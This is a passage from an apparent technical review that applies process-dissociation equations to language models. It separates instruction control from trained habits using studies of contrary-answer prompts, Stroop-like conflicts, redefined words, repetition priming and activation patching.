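No known published study fits process dissociation or the CNI model to a language model's own moral answers. The published use of process dissociation in this area concerns people who consulted a model. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another to argue from utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions and then gave their own judgements. The deontological version raised people's D and left U unchanged, and the utilitarian version did the reverse. Both effects were still present two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues did not estimate D and U for GPT-4o, and only checked that its arguments followed the intended principles.

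Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave the CNI dilemmas to language models. Six models rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, first alone and then after discussing it with one or two copies of themselves. The researchers used regression to compare the ratings for each kind of dilemma. Across all the models, discussion significantly raised ratings only where both consequences and norms favoured action (p = 0.045), which the researchers took as a sign of greater sensitivity to consequences.

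The CNI model would not predict that pattern. If consequences decided 60% of answers in the earlier example instead of 50%, the probability of acting would rise from 0.82 to 0.86 where the norm also required action, and from 0.62 to 0.70 where the norm forbade it. It would fall in the other two kinds of dilemma. Fitting the model would have tested this interpretation, but that requires choices between acting and not acting rather than ratings.

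Gawronski notes that the set of dilemmas is too small to estimate the parameters for individual people, but an experimenter can put each dilemma to a language model hundreds of times and record refusals separately. Without a moral instruction in the prompt, however, U and D would both describe trained dispositions. To test an instruction's effect, the experimenter could repeat the dilemmas while telling the model to judge only by consequences. The rise in U would measure how much control the instruction added, and D would measure how strongly the model still tended to reject harm when consequences did not determine its answer.

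## Language models told to give wrong answers

Language models learn from enormous numbers of questions with correct answers, so answering correctly is among their strongest trained tendencies. An instruction to answer wrongly opposes that tendency. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested five models on the same questions with an ordinary instruction and with a contrary one. Unlike Cohen and Kincaid in their association test, Farajidizaji and Raina published the rate of correct answers in each condition. These rates are enough to calculate C and A and to check whether the estimates make sense.

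### Two instructions for each question

The models are from the Qwen3.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and range from 0.8 billion (0.8B) to 27 billion (27B) parameters. They share an architecture and training recipe, so the differences between them come mainly from size. Each of the three tasks used three datasets.

| Task | Material | Ordinary instruction | Contrary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
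| Multiple choice (four options) | 1,436 reading-comprehension questions and two sets of science questions (1,165 and 500) | Choose the correct option | Choose an incorrect option |
| Sentiment | 3,276 short informal texts, 1,066 film-review snippets and 197 sentences of financial news | Say whether the text is positive or negative | Give the opposite sentiment |
| Arithmetic | Three sets of word problems (355, 1,218 and 180) | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

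For the first two tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina looked at the probabilities for the first token of the answer and counted the most likely permitted letter or word as the model's answer. This method rules out refusal, one of the third influences that complicate other tests. For arithmetic, the researchers took the final number in the written answer. They also switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

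In both conditions they scored the answers against the truth. A high score under the contrary instruction is therefore bad, because it means that the model kept giving the correct answer. But a low score can mean either that the model followed the instruction or that it could not answer the question in the first place. To separate these, Farajidizaji and Raina defined an Instruction-Following Failure Rate:

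failure rate = items correct under both instructions / items correct under the ordinary instruction

Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, and still gives the right answer to 20 of those 80 when the prompt asks for a wrong one. Its failure rate is 20/80, or 25%, leaving out the 20 questions it normally gets wrong.

### Reading comprehension

The inclusion rate is a model's accuracy under the ordinary instruction, and the exclusion rate is its accuracy under the contrary instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina did not use the process dissociation equations. The C and A values in the table come from applying those equations to their published reading comprehension accuracies, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

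| Model | Inclusion rate | Exclusion rate | Failure rate | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.702 | 0.690 | 95.7% | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 2B | 0.811 | 0.806 | 98.0% | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 4B | 0.906 | 0.749 | 80.7% | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 9B | 0.928 | 0.246 | 25.1% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 27B | 0.950 | 0.043 | 4.2% | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The two smallest models chose the correct option almost as often when the prompt told them to avoid it as when it didn't, so C is close to zero. C rises to 0.91 in the largest model, and the failure rate falls accordingly.

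Size had the opposite effect in older models. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) told models to give either a correct or an incorrect answer in nine tasks. Larger versions of GPT-3 did better when told to answer correctly and worse when told to answer incorrectly, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size. That average equals (1 + C)/2, so C was always about zero. The larger models had learned more of the correct answers, and they gave them under both instructions.

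Training may explain the difference. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) trained several sizes of GPT-2 on film reviews with an added verdict. Larger models were worse at completing negated sentences when 0.01% of the verdicts contained a negation, but better when 1% did.

The estimates of A for Qwen3.5 are harder to believe than those of C. The value of 0.46 for the 27B model would mean that it answers fewer than half the questions correctly without an effective instruction, which is worse than the 0.8B model. Farajidizaji and Raina did not run the models without an instruction, but a model that scores 95% when the prompt asks for the correct answer is very unlikely to score 46% when the prompt contains only the passage, question and options.

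The formula for A can be rearranged to show where the low value comes from. Since 1 − C is the exclusion rate plus the share of items the model gets wrong under the ordinary instruction,

A = exclusion rate / (exclusion rate + ordinary error rate)

For the 27B model this is 0.0425/(0.0425 + 0.0499) = 0.46. The equations treat every ordinary mistake as a case where the instruction had no effect and the disposition then failed to produce the correct answer. But the model probably made most of these mistakes because it could not work out the answer, which no instruction to answer correctly could have changed.

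### When a mistake looks like disobedience

The sentiment results show the problem more clearly, because only two answers are possible. On the short informal texts, the 0.8B model gave the true sentiment in 88.1% of answers under the ordinary instruction and 89.0% under the contrary one. C is therefore −0.01, which is impossible for a probability. The 27B model's rates were 90.2% and 10.0%, which give C = 0.80 and A = 0.51.

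Each model judged the same texts under both instructions, so the two accuracies and the failure rate together show how often each combination of answers occurred. Farajidizaji and Raina did not publish this breakdown. The percentages below are approximate because they come from averages over the three wordings.

| Ordinary instruction | Contrary instruction | 0.8B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentiment | True sentiment | 84.3% | 2.5% |
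| True sentiment | False sentiment | 3.8% | 87.8% |
| False sentiment | True sentiment | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| False sentiment | False sentiment | 7.2% | 2.2% |

C is the second row minus the third. For the 0.8B model, slightly more answers changed from false to true than from true to false, so C is negative. The model changed its answer on 39% of the texts it had misjudged but only 4% of those it had judged correctly. The misjudged texts were probably borderline cases, where almost any change to the prompt could change the answer. If so, the 3.8% that look like obedience may also be due to instability.

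A value of −0.01 could easily differ from zero by chance, since the gap between the two instructions is no larger than the differences between wordings. But the 0.8B model was also slightly more accurate under the contrary instruction on the other two sentiment datasets. Some of the contrary wordings told the model to determine the correct sentiment first, which may have raised its accuracy.

The 27B model has a different problem. Under the contrary instruction, it gave the true sentiment for about 10% of the texts, and the equations count all of these as failures of control. But the model had misclassified three quarters of these texts under the ordinary instruction. Suppose a text reads "Great, another delay". The true sentiment is negative, but a model that misses the sarcasm will answer "positive". If the prompt then asks for the opposite, the model will answer "negative". The equations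 count this as a failure because it matches the true sentiment, even though the model followed the instruction.

The 27B model failed on only 2.7% of the texts it normally judged correctly. An A of 0.51 mostly reflects the model's reversal of its own mistakes, so it is a poor measure of the model's tendency to report the true sentiment.

### Answering wrongly requires the right answer

A model told to give a wrong answer has to identify the right one in order to avoid it, whereas it can easily obey a ban on mentioning goblins without knowing anything about them. If it can't identify the right answer, it may pick a wrong option by accident, or pick the right one while trying to be wrong. The model needs the same knowledge to answer correctly by habit, so control and disposition depend on each other in any test of this kind.

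Zhang and colleagues built this dependence into a formula for two-option questions that contain a negation, such as what a child does not want. To answer one, a model has to answer the original question and then switch to the other option. Let p be its accuracy on the original question and f the probability that it switches. It answers the negated question correctly if it is right about the original and switches, or wrong about the original and does not:

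accuracy on the negated question = pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

In the sentiment test, a wrong answer to the negated question corresponds to giving the true sentiment under the contrary instruction. The exclusion rate is therefore p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, and the inclusion rate is p. Subtracting one from the other gives

estimated C = f(2p − 1)

For a model that always switches (f = 1), the exclusion rate is 1 − p and the estimate of C is 2p − 1. The estimate of A is then

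(1 − p)/(2 − 2p) = 0.50

A perfectly obedient model that sometimes makes mistakes has an A of 0.50 on this test, whatever its accuracy. If it is 90% accurate, its C is 0.80. The 27B model has almost exactly these values. Its C is below 1 because it misjudges some texts, and its A is near 0.50 because there are two answers to choose from.

The value of A changes when there are more possible answers. If an obedient model misjudges a four-option question and then chooses evenly among the three remaining options, A is 0.25. If it has to double its answer, doubling a mistaken one almost never produces the correct original number, so A is close to zero. A would therefore suggest a moderate disposition in the first task and none in the second, even though the model is perfectly obedient in both.

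Because of real failures, A depends heavily on how many mistakes a model makes. The table compares the 27B model's results on the three sentiment datasets.

| Texts | Ordinary errors | Exclusion rate | Failure rate | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short informal texts | 9.8% | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews | 8.0% | 14.0% | 8.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Financial news | 0.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.97 | 0.84 |

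The failure rates for the informal texts and the financial news are nearly the same, but A is 0.51 for the informal texts and 0.84 for the financial news. The model misjudged only one of the 197 financial sentences under the ordinary instruction. Under the contrary instruction, it gave the true sentiment for an average of 5.3 sentences, so A is 5.3/(5.3 + 1) = 0.84. If the model had made five more mistakes under the ordinary instruction, with the same number of failures under the contrary one, A would have been 0.47.

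Shared knowledge also explains why A falls as control improves. Suppose a model knows the answers to 95% of the questions, never guesses correctly, and would give every answer it knows if it had no instruction. Its disposition is then 0.95. The table shows the equations' estimates when the contrary instruction works on different proportions of the questions the model can answer.

| Contrary instruction works on | Inclusion rate | Exclusion rate | Estimated C | Estimated A |
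|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

In this invented case, the disposition is the same in every row and only control changes. A change in control can also produce the drop in A from 0.89 to 0.46 between the 4B and 27B models in reading comprehension. The redundancy formula, which sets A equal to the inclusion rate, would give the right value of A in every row of the invented case. For the Qwen3.5 reading results, it gives an A that rises steadily from 0.70 to 0.95, which is a more plausible account of how the tendency to answer correctly changes with model size.

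The estimate of C in this example is the proportion of answers the model knows multiplied by the proportion of those answers on which the contrary instruction works. A difference in C between two models can therefore come from knowledge alone. On MultiArith, the smallest set of arithmetic problems, the 9B model solved 78.3% of the problems under the ordinary instruction and the 27B model solved 97.0%. On the problems it could solve, the larger model ignored the doubling instruction more than three times as often, with a failure rate of 17.7% compared with 5.2%. C still rose from 0.74 to 0.80 because the larger model solved more problems, so C alone would suggest that it had more control.

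### What testing the same item twice adds

The failure rate avoids most of these problems because it uses only items that the model got right under the ordinary instruction. This selection makes the inclusion rate 1, and the exclusion rate is the failure rate. The standard equations then give C = 1 − failure rate and A = 1. So the failure rate measures control on items the model can apparently answer, but it does not estimate the disposition, because the selection fixes A at 1.

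A researcher who tested one set of items with the ordinary instruction and another set with the contrary one could calculate C and A but not the failure rate, because the two overall accuracies do not show which of the model's correct answers stayed correct under the contrary instruction. Zhang and colleagues' formula needs only those accuracies. For the informal texts, it implies that the 27B model switched its answer 99.7% of the time. The paired results show a rate of about 95%: 97% for texts the model had judged correctly and 77% for texts it had misjudged.

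That comparison scores a model against its own earlier answer, not the correct answer. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework for models that process both images and text, does the same. It tells a model to relabel the options of a multiple-choice question and counts how often the new label corresponds to the model's original answer. A model whose original answers were wrong can still get full credit for following the instruction.

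Comparing answers this way works best when there is only one way to obey. In the sentiment task, each judgement has a single opposite, so a model that misjudges a text and reverses its judgement is easy to recognise. In the multiple-choice task, any of three wrong options will do, and a model that chose at random would comply 75% of the time. Doubling is the most informative of the three tasks, because few models would produce exactly twice their ordinary answer by accident. If a model's ordinary answer to a problem was 15 and it answers 30 under the contrary instruction, it almost certainly followed the instruction, even if the correct answer was 12. Farajidizaji and Raina checked only whether the model gave the original correct number, so none of 24, 30 or 17 would count as a failure.

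Correct answers can also be lucky guesses, especially in the smaller models. The 0.8B model answered 57.5% of the smaller set of science questions correctly. If it guessed evenly among the four options whenever it did not know, about a quarter of its correct answers were guesses. Under a different prompt, some of these guesses would be wrong and would be counted as obedience. The model's failure rate of 70.6% on this set may therefore be too low.

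A model may fail a task it has already solved when the prompt changes. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took tasks that a model had solved and added requirements that its successful answer already met, such as a certain length or style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 85.0% of the questions that involved combining several facts, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 58.4%. The added requirements do not account for all such failures. In a check on mathematics, six models failed 2% to 7% of the problems they had previously solved when given a longer paraphrase of the original task, compared with 9% to 14% when given the requirements.

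If a contrary instruction's only effect were to disrupt a model as much as the harmless requirements disrupted Claude, the failure rate would be 85%. The remaining 15% would look like compliance even though the model had no control. An extra run with an irrelevant instruction would measure this disruption.

Another useful comparison is an instruction that is unusual but does not oppose the disposition. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, tested models with ordinary labels, reversed labels and neutral ones, such as "lake" for positive and "river" for negative. GPT-4 did about as well with neutral labels as with ordinary ones but scored 15.7 points lower with reversed labels. Since it could apply an arbitrary rule, most of that loss must have come from the conflict with the labels' ordinary meanings. Farajidizaji and Raina had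 no neutral condition, so their results leave open whether the smallest Qwen3.5 models failed because of a strong habit of answering correctly or because they could not follow any two-step instruction.

### Classifying the wrong answers

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) approached the same problem in *KCIF* by examining what kind of wrong answer a model gives. They added 13 types of instruction to existing multiple-choice questions and tested models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some instructions were to print the correct answer in capitals or backwards. Another, closely resembling the doubling task, was to add one to the correct answer if it was a number.

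Suppose the correct option is 12, one of the wrong options is 15, and the prompt tells the model to add one. The correct answer is then 13. If the model answers 12, it solved the problem but ignored the instruction, which is the only error that Farajidizaji and Raina's measure would detect. If it answers 16, it followed the instruction but chose the wrong option. Murthy and colleagues' software recognises these cases automatically, without a paired test, and could classify about 80% of errors. An answer of 15 counts as both a knowledge error and an instruction error, so the two categories overlap and their rates cannot simply be used as the two terms of an equation.

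GPT-4o chose the right option label for 81% of the questions, but its score fell by 32 points when it was told to add one. Larger models generally lost less. Averaged over the kinds of instruction, Qwen2.5 lost 90.5% of its original score at 1.5 billion parameters and 37.3% at 72 billion. Qwen3.5 shows the same trend, although the failure rates of its bigger models are much lower than these losses. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Murthy and colleagues required the exact modified answer, so a missing full stop or a copying slip counted as an error, whereas Farajidizaji and Raina counted only a return to the original answer as an error.

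Scores in *KCIF* can also fall for reasons other than habit. Some instructions did not apply to the question, such as an instruction to add one when the answer was a word. The right response was then to print the answer unchanged, so the instruction did not conflict with habit, but scores still fell, typically by 5% to 20%. Qi and colleagues' harmless requirements similarly disrupted performance without opposing any habit.

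### Wording and written reasoning

Small changes in the contrary instruction sometimes had large effects. On the financial sentences, when the prompt asked for the opposite sentiment, the 9B model gave the true one in an average of 55.5% of its answers across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 45.1 percentage points. Three percentages can have that average and spread only if one is below 10% and another is above 80%. Under the ordinary instruction, the model's accuracy was about 94% whichever wording Farajidizaji and Raina used. The average C of 0.38 therefore combines a value above 0.8 for one contrary wording with a value below 0.2 for another.

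All three contrary wordings told the model to give the wrong sentiment label. The first told it to classify the text and return the opposite sentiment. The second told it to determine the correct sentiment, then output the opposite label. The third told it to identify the correct sentiment, not to output that label, and to output the incorrect one instead. Farajidizaji and Raina published only averages and standard deviations, so readers cannot tell which wording worked.

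Wording mattered most for the middle-sized models. On the same financial sentences, the standard deviation across wordings was 25.2 points for the 4B model, compared with 1.5 points for the 0.8B model, which ignored every version of the instruction, and 1.3 points for the 27B model, which followed every version. The average failure rate rose from 32.5% in the 4B model to 57.3% in the 9B model, but results varied so much between wordings that this is weak evidence that the larger model was less likely to follow the instruction.

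Given these results, an estimate of C measures only control by a particular sentence, because a model that ignores one sentence may follow a paraphrase of it. The results also make invariance doubtful for most of the prompt pairs, because the contrary instructions were often longer than the ordinary ones and spelled out more steps. One multiple-choice pair avoids this problem because its prompts differ only in whether they ask the model to answer the question "correctly" or "incorrectly". Separate results for that pair would be a better basis for the equations than an average over all three.

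Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can affect the result as much as the wording of the prompt. With thinking switched off, the Qwen3.5 models had to choose a wrong option in their first token, without first writing down the right one. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gave models sets of simple questions and told them to answer a certain number correctly and the rest incorrectly. On the English questions, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 58.4 out of 100, and the version that does not scored 21.9. OpenAI's o3-mini, which also reasons first, scored 93.9, and GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 30.8.

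Reasoning does not guarantee success. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored only 32.6, and the models that Murthy and colleagues tested also wrote out their reasoning before answering. The *Inverse IFEval* task also requires counting, so a model can fail by getting six questions right instead of five. The language of the prompt also made a large difference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 94.6 on the Chinese questions, 36 points more than on the English ones.

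## Conflicts between a word's usual meaning and the instructed answer

A model told to answer wrongly has to find the right answer first, so following the instruction depends on the same knowledge as its habit of answering correctly. The Stroop task (1935) avoids this problem. If GREEN is printed in red ink, the instruction to name the ink colour calls for "red", but the habit of reading favours "green". The instructed answer depends only on the ink, so a person can follow the instruction without knowing what the word says.

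In 1994 Lindsay and Jacoby applied process dissociation to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. They used congruent trials, where the word and ink agree, as the inclusion condition, and incongruent trials, where the two conflict, as the exclusion condition. People rarely name the wrong colour if they have enough time, so the experimenters set a short deadline and counted late answers as errors.

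They also reversed the usual dominance rule. Reading is so fast and so well practised that they assumed the word decides the answer whenever both influences operate. With A for word reading and C for colour naming, the equations become

correct on congruent trials = A + C(1 − A)

correct on incongruent trials = C(1 − A)

Subtraction now gives A, and dividing the incongruent rate by 1 − A gives C. By these equations, A fell from 0.56 to 0.30 when conflict became more frequent, while C barely changed. Balota also reports another experiment with the same manipulation, in which A fell from 0.53 to 0.27 and C stayed nearly the same (0.59 and 0.58). Making the colours harder to see lowered C but did not change A. C also predicted how well people named the colour of items that contained no letters, where reading could not affect their answers.

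### Two dominance rules, one set of data

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the task to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Each trial contained a word and a colour label, and the model had to name the label and ignore the word. Accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones. In published data from people, it fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

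Hou and colleagues did not use the process dissociation equations, but their averages are enough to apply them. If word reading wins conflicts, as Lindsay and Jacoby assumed, then

A = 0.926 − 0.555 = 0.37

C = 0.555/(1 − 0.371) = 0.88

If control wins, a model names the right colour on an incongruent trial only when control operates, so C is simply 0.555. On congruent trials, word reading supplies the right answer on some of the remaining trials, which gives

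A = (0.926 − 0.555)/(1 − 0.555) = 0.83

The table adds the same calculations for people.

| Group | Which influence wins | A (word reading) | C (control) | Predicted rate of answering with the word | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Word reading | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.376 |
| Models | Control | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.376 |
| People | Word reading | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.042 |
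| People | Control | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.042 |

The explanation for the models' difficulty depends on whether the word's usual meaning or control is assumed to determine the answer when the two conflict. If the usual meaning does, the models' control is almost as good as people's, and their problem is a reading habit seven times as strong. If control does, their reading habit is only a little stronger than people's, and their problem is weak control.

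The observed rate of word answers cannot distinguish between the two rules, because both predict the same rate. Under either rule, the answer on a congruent trial is wrong only when neither influence operates. On an incongruent trial where at least one operates, the answer is either the colour or the word. The rate of word answers must therefore equal congruent accuracy minus incongruent accuracy, whichever influence determines the answer when both operate. The close match between the predicted and observed rates for the models shows only that other kinds of error were about equally common on both kinds of trial (7.4% and 6.9%).

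These averages also cover very different models. In the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points under conflict, compared with 5 for people, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysing each model separately would give better estimates of A and C but would not help choose between the rules, which make the same prediction for every model.

A neutral condition could show whether control or word reading takes precedence when the two conflict. If the experimenter replaces the word with a row of symbols such as &&&&, there is no colour word to read, and accuracy should equal C. That means 88% if reading takes precedence and 56% if control does. Hou and colleagues report no neutral condition for the Stroop task. Another option is to repeat the instruction to name the colour, to strengthen control. If control takes precedence, this should reduce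 the number of word answers. If reading does, it should reduce only the other errors, unless repeating the instruction also weakens the tendency to read the word.

### A near-neutral condition with images

An experiment on models that process images comes close to the neutral test. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 images by writing ten colour words in each of ten ink colours. The models they tested included CLIP, which scores how well captions match an image. For each image, CLIP chose among ten captions that differed only in the ink colour they named.

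CLIP was at ceiling on the ten congruent images but chose the right ink colour for only about 20% of the incongruent ones. With scrambled letters in place of the colour words, it chose the right ink colour about 78% of the time.

A rough test of the two rules with 0.78 as C, which Teker and colleagues did not carry out, suggests that the word takes precedence over control in CLIP. If control took precedence, CLIP should also have chosen the right ink for about 78% of the incongruent images, but its rate was 0.20. If the word took precedence, that rate would equal 0.78 × (1 − A), so A would be 0.74. The predicted accuracy on congruent images would then be 0.94, which is compatible with a perfect score on ten images.

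This may not apply to chatbots, because CLIP matches captions to images and cannot follow an instruction. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct can follow instructions, and it gave the right ink colour for 60.0% of the incongruent images when a short prompt asked for it. With a longer prompt that also told it to ignore the written word, it was right for only 31.1%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. The same concern applies to a ban that names goblins. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine further wordings.

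### Words with a new definition

The Stroop task tests a habit of reading. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studies a related conflict by giving familiar words temporary new meanings. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The definition favours "forest", while the usual meaning favours "hospital". The neutral version replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", and keeps the same two candidate answers.

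Wang measured how strongly each model preferred the instructed answer by subtracting the log probability of "hospital" from that of "forest". Interference is how much smaller this preference is in the conflict version than in the neutral one. Average interference was positive in all 11 models tested, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. This means the word's usual meaning reduced the odds of the instructed answer over the alternative by a factor of 4 to 15.

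Ordinary scoring could miss this effect. In the "doctor" example, one version of Gemma 2 gave "forest" odds of about 3,000 to 1 over "hospital" with the conflict, compared with about 17 million to 1 in the neutral version. The model would almost always comply in both cases, so C would be 1 and A would be undefined. Log probabilities show the change in odds even when the output stays the same.

Wang measured each model's usual association separately by asking for a word related to "doctor" without any new definition and recording how far the model preferred "hospital" to "forest". For three of the four kinds of redefinition, a stronger initial preference went with more interference. For the fourth, antonyms, where a prompt might define "hot" as "cold", the relation was too weak to distinguish from zero.

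Even where the relation held, each extra unit of preference for the familiar answer added only 0.15 to 0.20 units of interference. If the definition had added a fixed amount of support for "forest" and left the old association at full strength, each extra unit should have added about one. So the definition may weaken the old association as well as compete with it, which would violate invariance. But a noisy measure of the initial preference would also flatten the relation, and the study can't separate these explanations.

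### Repeated words before and after instruction training

Another way to separate habit from control is to compare an instruction-tuned model with its base version, which has only been pretrained. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) did this for repetition priming, in which processing a word once makes it easier to process again. They tested seven base models and eight instruction-tuned models, most of them later versions of the same seven.

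The models classified nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, and the prompt kept the earlier words and answers. The researchers measured how much the log odds of the correct answer rose between the first appearance and the last.

| Group | Effect of repetition | Effect of a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Large gain in all seven (5.0 to 6.9) | None found |
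| Instruction-tuned models | Smaller gain in most, a loss in two | Less gain in most |
| People (40) | Faster (648 to 539 milliseconds) and more accurate (92.3% to 97.1%) | Less gain in speed |

Base and instruction-tuned models differed in a similar way on a second task, completing sentences with a missing word. Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, instruction-tuned models process them in a controlled way, and people fall in between.

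The main task can't provide estimates of C and A because repetition and instruction always favoured the same answer. A lack of decay is also weaker evidence of automatic processing in a language model than in a person. A person's memory of a word fades over 15 trials, but the model still has the word and its answer in the prompt.

Base models might simply have copied the earlier answer. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models' gain fell to 0.70 on average, about 15% of its original size. Most of the effect therefore depended on having those answers in the prompt, but some of it did not. Another test also suggests that copying doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers taught the models to label living things A, then switched the label to B. Copying the old answer would then have hurt performance, yet three of the seven base models still did significantly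 better on words they had seen before the switch. None of the instruction-tuned models did.

Without the earlier answers, repetition made most instruction-tuned models worse. Ren and Wang see this as a sign that these models re-evaluate the word in its context. They acknowledge that training might instead have taught the models to avoid repetition, which would be a new habit rather than an increase in control. Only the instruction-tuned models received their prompts in a chat format, so some of the difference between them and the base models may come from the format.

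### One mechanism or two

Ren and Wang infer two kinds of processing from differences in how a response behaves. Psychologists had long done the same with the Stroop task. Reading is faster than colour naming and interferes with it, while colours hardly interfere with reading. Reading therefore seemed automatic and colour naming controlled. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, argued that a single kind of mechanism could produce this pattern.

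They drew on an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar, who taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. After a day of practice, a shape's colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming its colour. By the usual criteria, colour naming was the automatic process. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed. The strength of colour naming relative to the competing task had changed, since colour naming could hardly have gone from controlled to automatic and back again.

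Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network with one pathway for colours and one for words, both leading to the same responses. The pathways work in the same way and differ only in strength, which grows with practice. Two other units represent the instructions to name the colour or read the word. Switching on the colour unit makes the colour pathway as responsive as possible and leaves the word pathway only weakly responsive, but a strong enough word signal still gets through. According to *The Stroop legacy*, a review of Stroop task methods, this account dominates the literature.

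A single graded mechanism can also produce the kind of evidence used to support process dissociation, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the colour and the word each send a signal to the response. The word's strength is added to the colour's on congruent trials and subtracted from it on incongruent trials. If the result is x, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The table shows the results of applying Lindsay and Jacoby's equations to these probabilities.

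| Colour strength | Word strength | Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy | Estimated A | Estimated C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Halving the word's strength lowers A by 0.30 and C by only 0.04, much like the effect of frequent conflict in Lindsay and Jacoby's experiment. Halving the colour's strength mainly lowers C. The equations assume that each process either operates or fails to operate on a given trial. Nothing in the calculation works that way, yet an experimenter would probably report selective influence in both directions and conclude that there were two independent processes.

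Balota reports that Lindsay and Jacoby accepted that their results fitted parallel models like that of Cohen and colleagues, and that they meant the procedure to estimate relative contributions, not to choose between models. *Stroop Process Dissociations* (Trainham, Lindsay and Jacoby, 1997), a reply to critics, describes a model that shares the procedure's assumptions and shows that it can simulate both accuracy and speed. The simulation shows that the assumptions could be true, but a graded model may fit the same results.

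The method keeps much of its value for language models despite the objection. A developer wants to know whether a response comes from the prompt or from training, and these are different sources even if one mechanism combines them. In the invented calculation, the estimates still correctly show whether a change mainly affected the word or the colour.

The numerical values of A and C are less trustworthy. With a colour strength of 1 and a word strength of 2, the estimate of A is 0.68, but the word alone would produce its answer with probability 0.88. The estimate of C is 0.85, but the colour alone would give an accuracy of only 0.73. A developer who read A as the rate to expect without the instruction would predict too low a rate. Runs with only one of the two signals would reveal the error if they were precise enough. For CLIP, a graded model that treats each choice as between two colours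 predicts 98% accuracy on congruent images, and the all-or-none model predicts 94%, a difference too small to detect with ten images.

### Evidence from inside the models

Examining a network's parts directly might also show whether control is separate from habit. Wang used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. In five small models, Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later mention of the word. This restored between 92% and 106% of the preference that the conflict had removed.

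The prompts contain different words at two of those points, so restoring the preference there is partly like replacing "hot" with a neutral word. The activation at the new meaning is more informative, because that word is the same in both prompts. When Wang took this activation from an unrelated item, the preference recovered less than with the matching activation in all 142 cases. The log score fell by 6 to 15 units for the instructed answer and by 2 to 3 units for the familiar one, relative to the matching activation.

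Support for the two answers can therefore change by very different amounts. But the unrelated item generally had a different new meaning, so patching may only have removed information about which answer the prompt required, without impairing control. The patched items were also all antonyms, the only group in which a stronger habit did not predict more interference.

Ren and Wang disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. In the base version of Llama 3, this reduced the gain from repetition from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, the gain barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. The heads clearly contribute to priming in the base model. The tuned model's result is harder to interpret because attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted priming there. The method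 may have selected heads that had little effect in that model, so the small change is not evidence that a separate control process blocks their influence.

Wang also cites studies by research groups led by Qinan Yu, Francesco Ortu and Zhuoran Jin, which identify attention heads that promote memorised answers or answers from the prompt. If the two influences depend on separate parts of the model, it would be easier to change one without the other. This separation would not prove that they work in different ways, since the network of Cohen and colleagues also has separate pathways, and those work in the same way. That network also has control units that change the balance between the pathways without carrying information about the answer. Finding a similar switch in a language model would show that control can be adjusted separately, but it would fit the single-mechanism account just as well.

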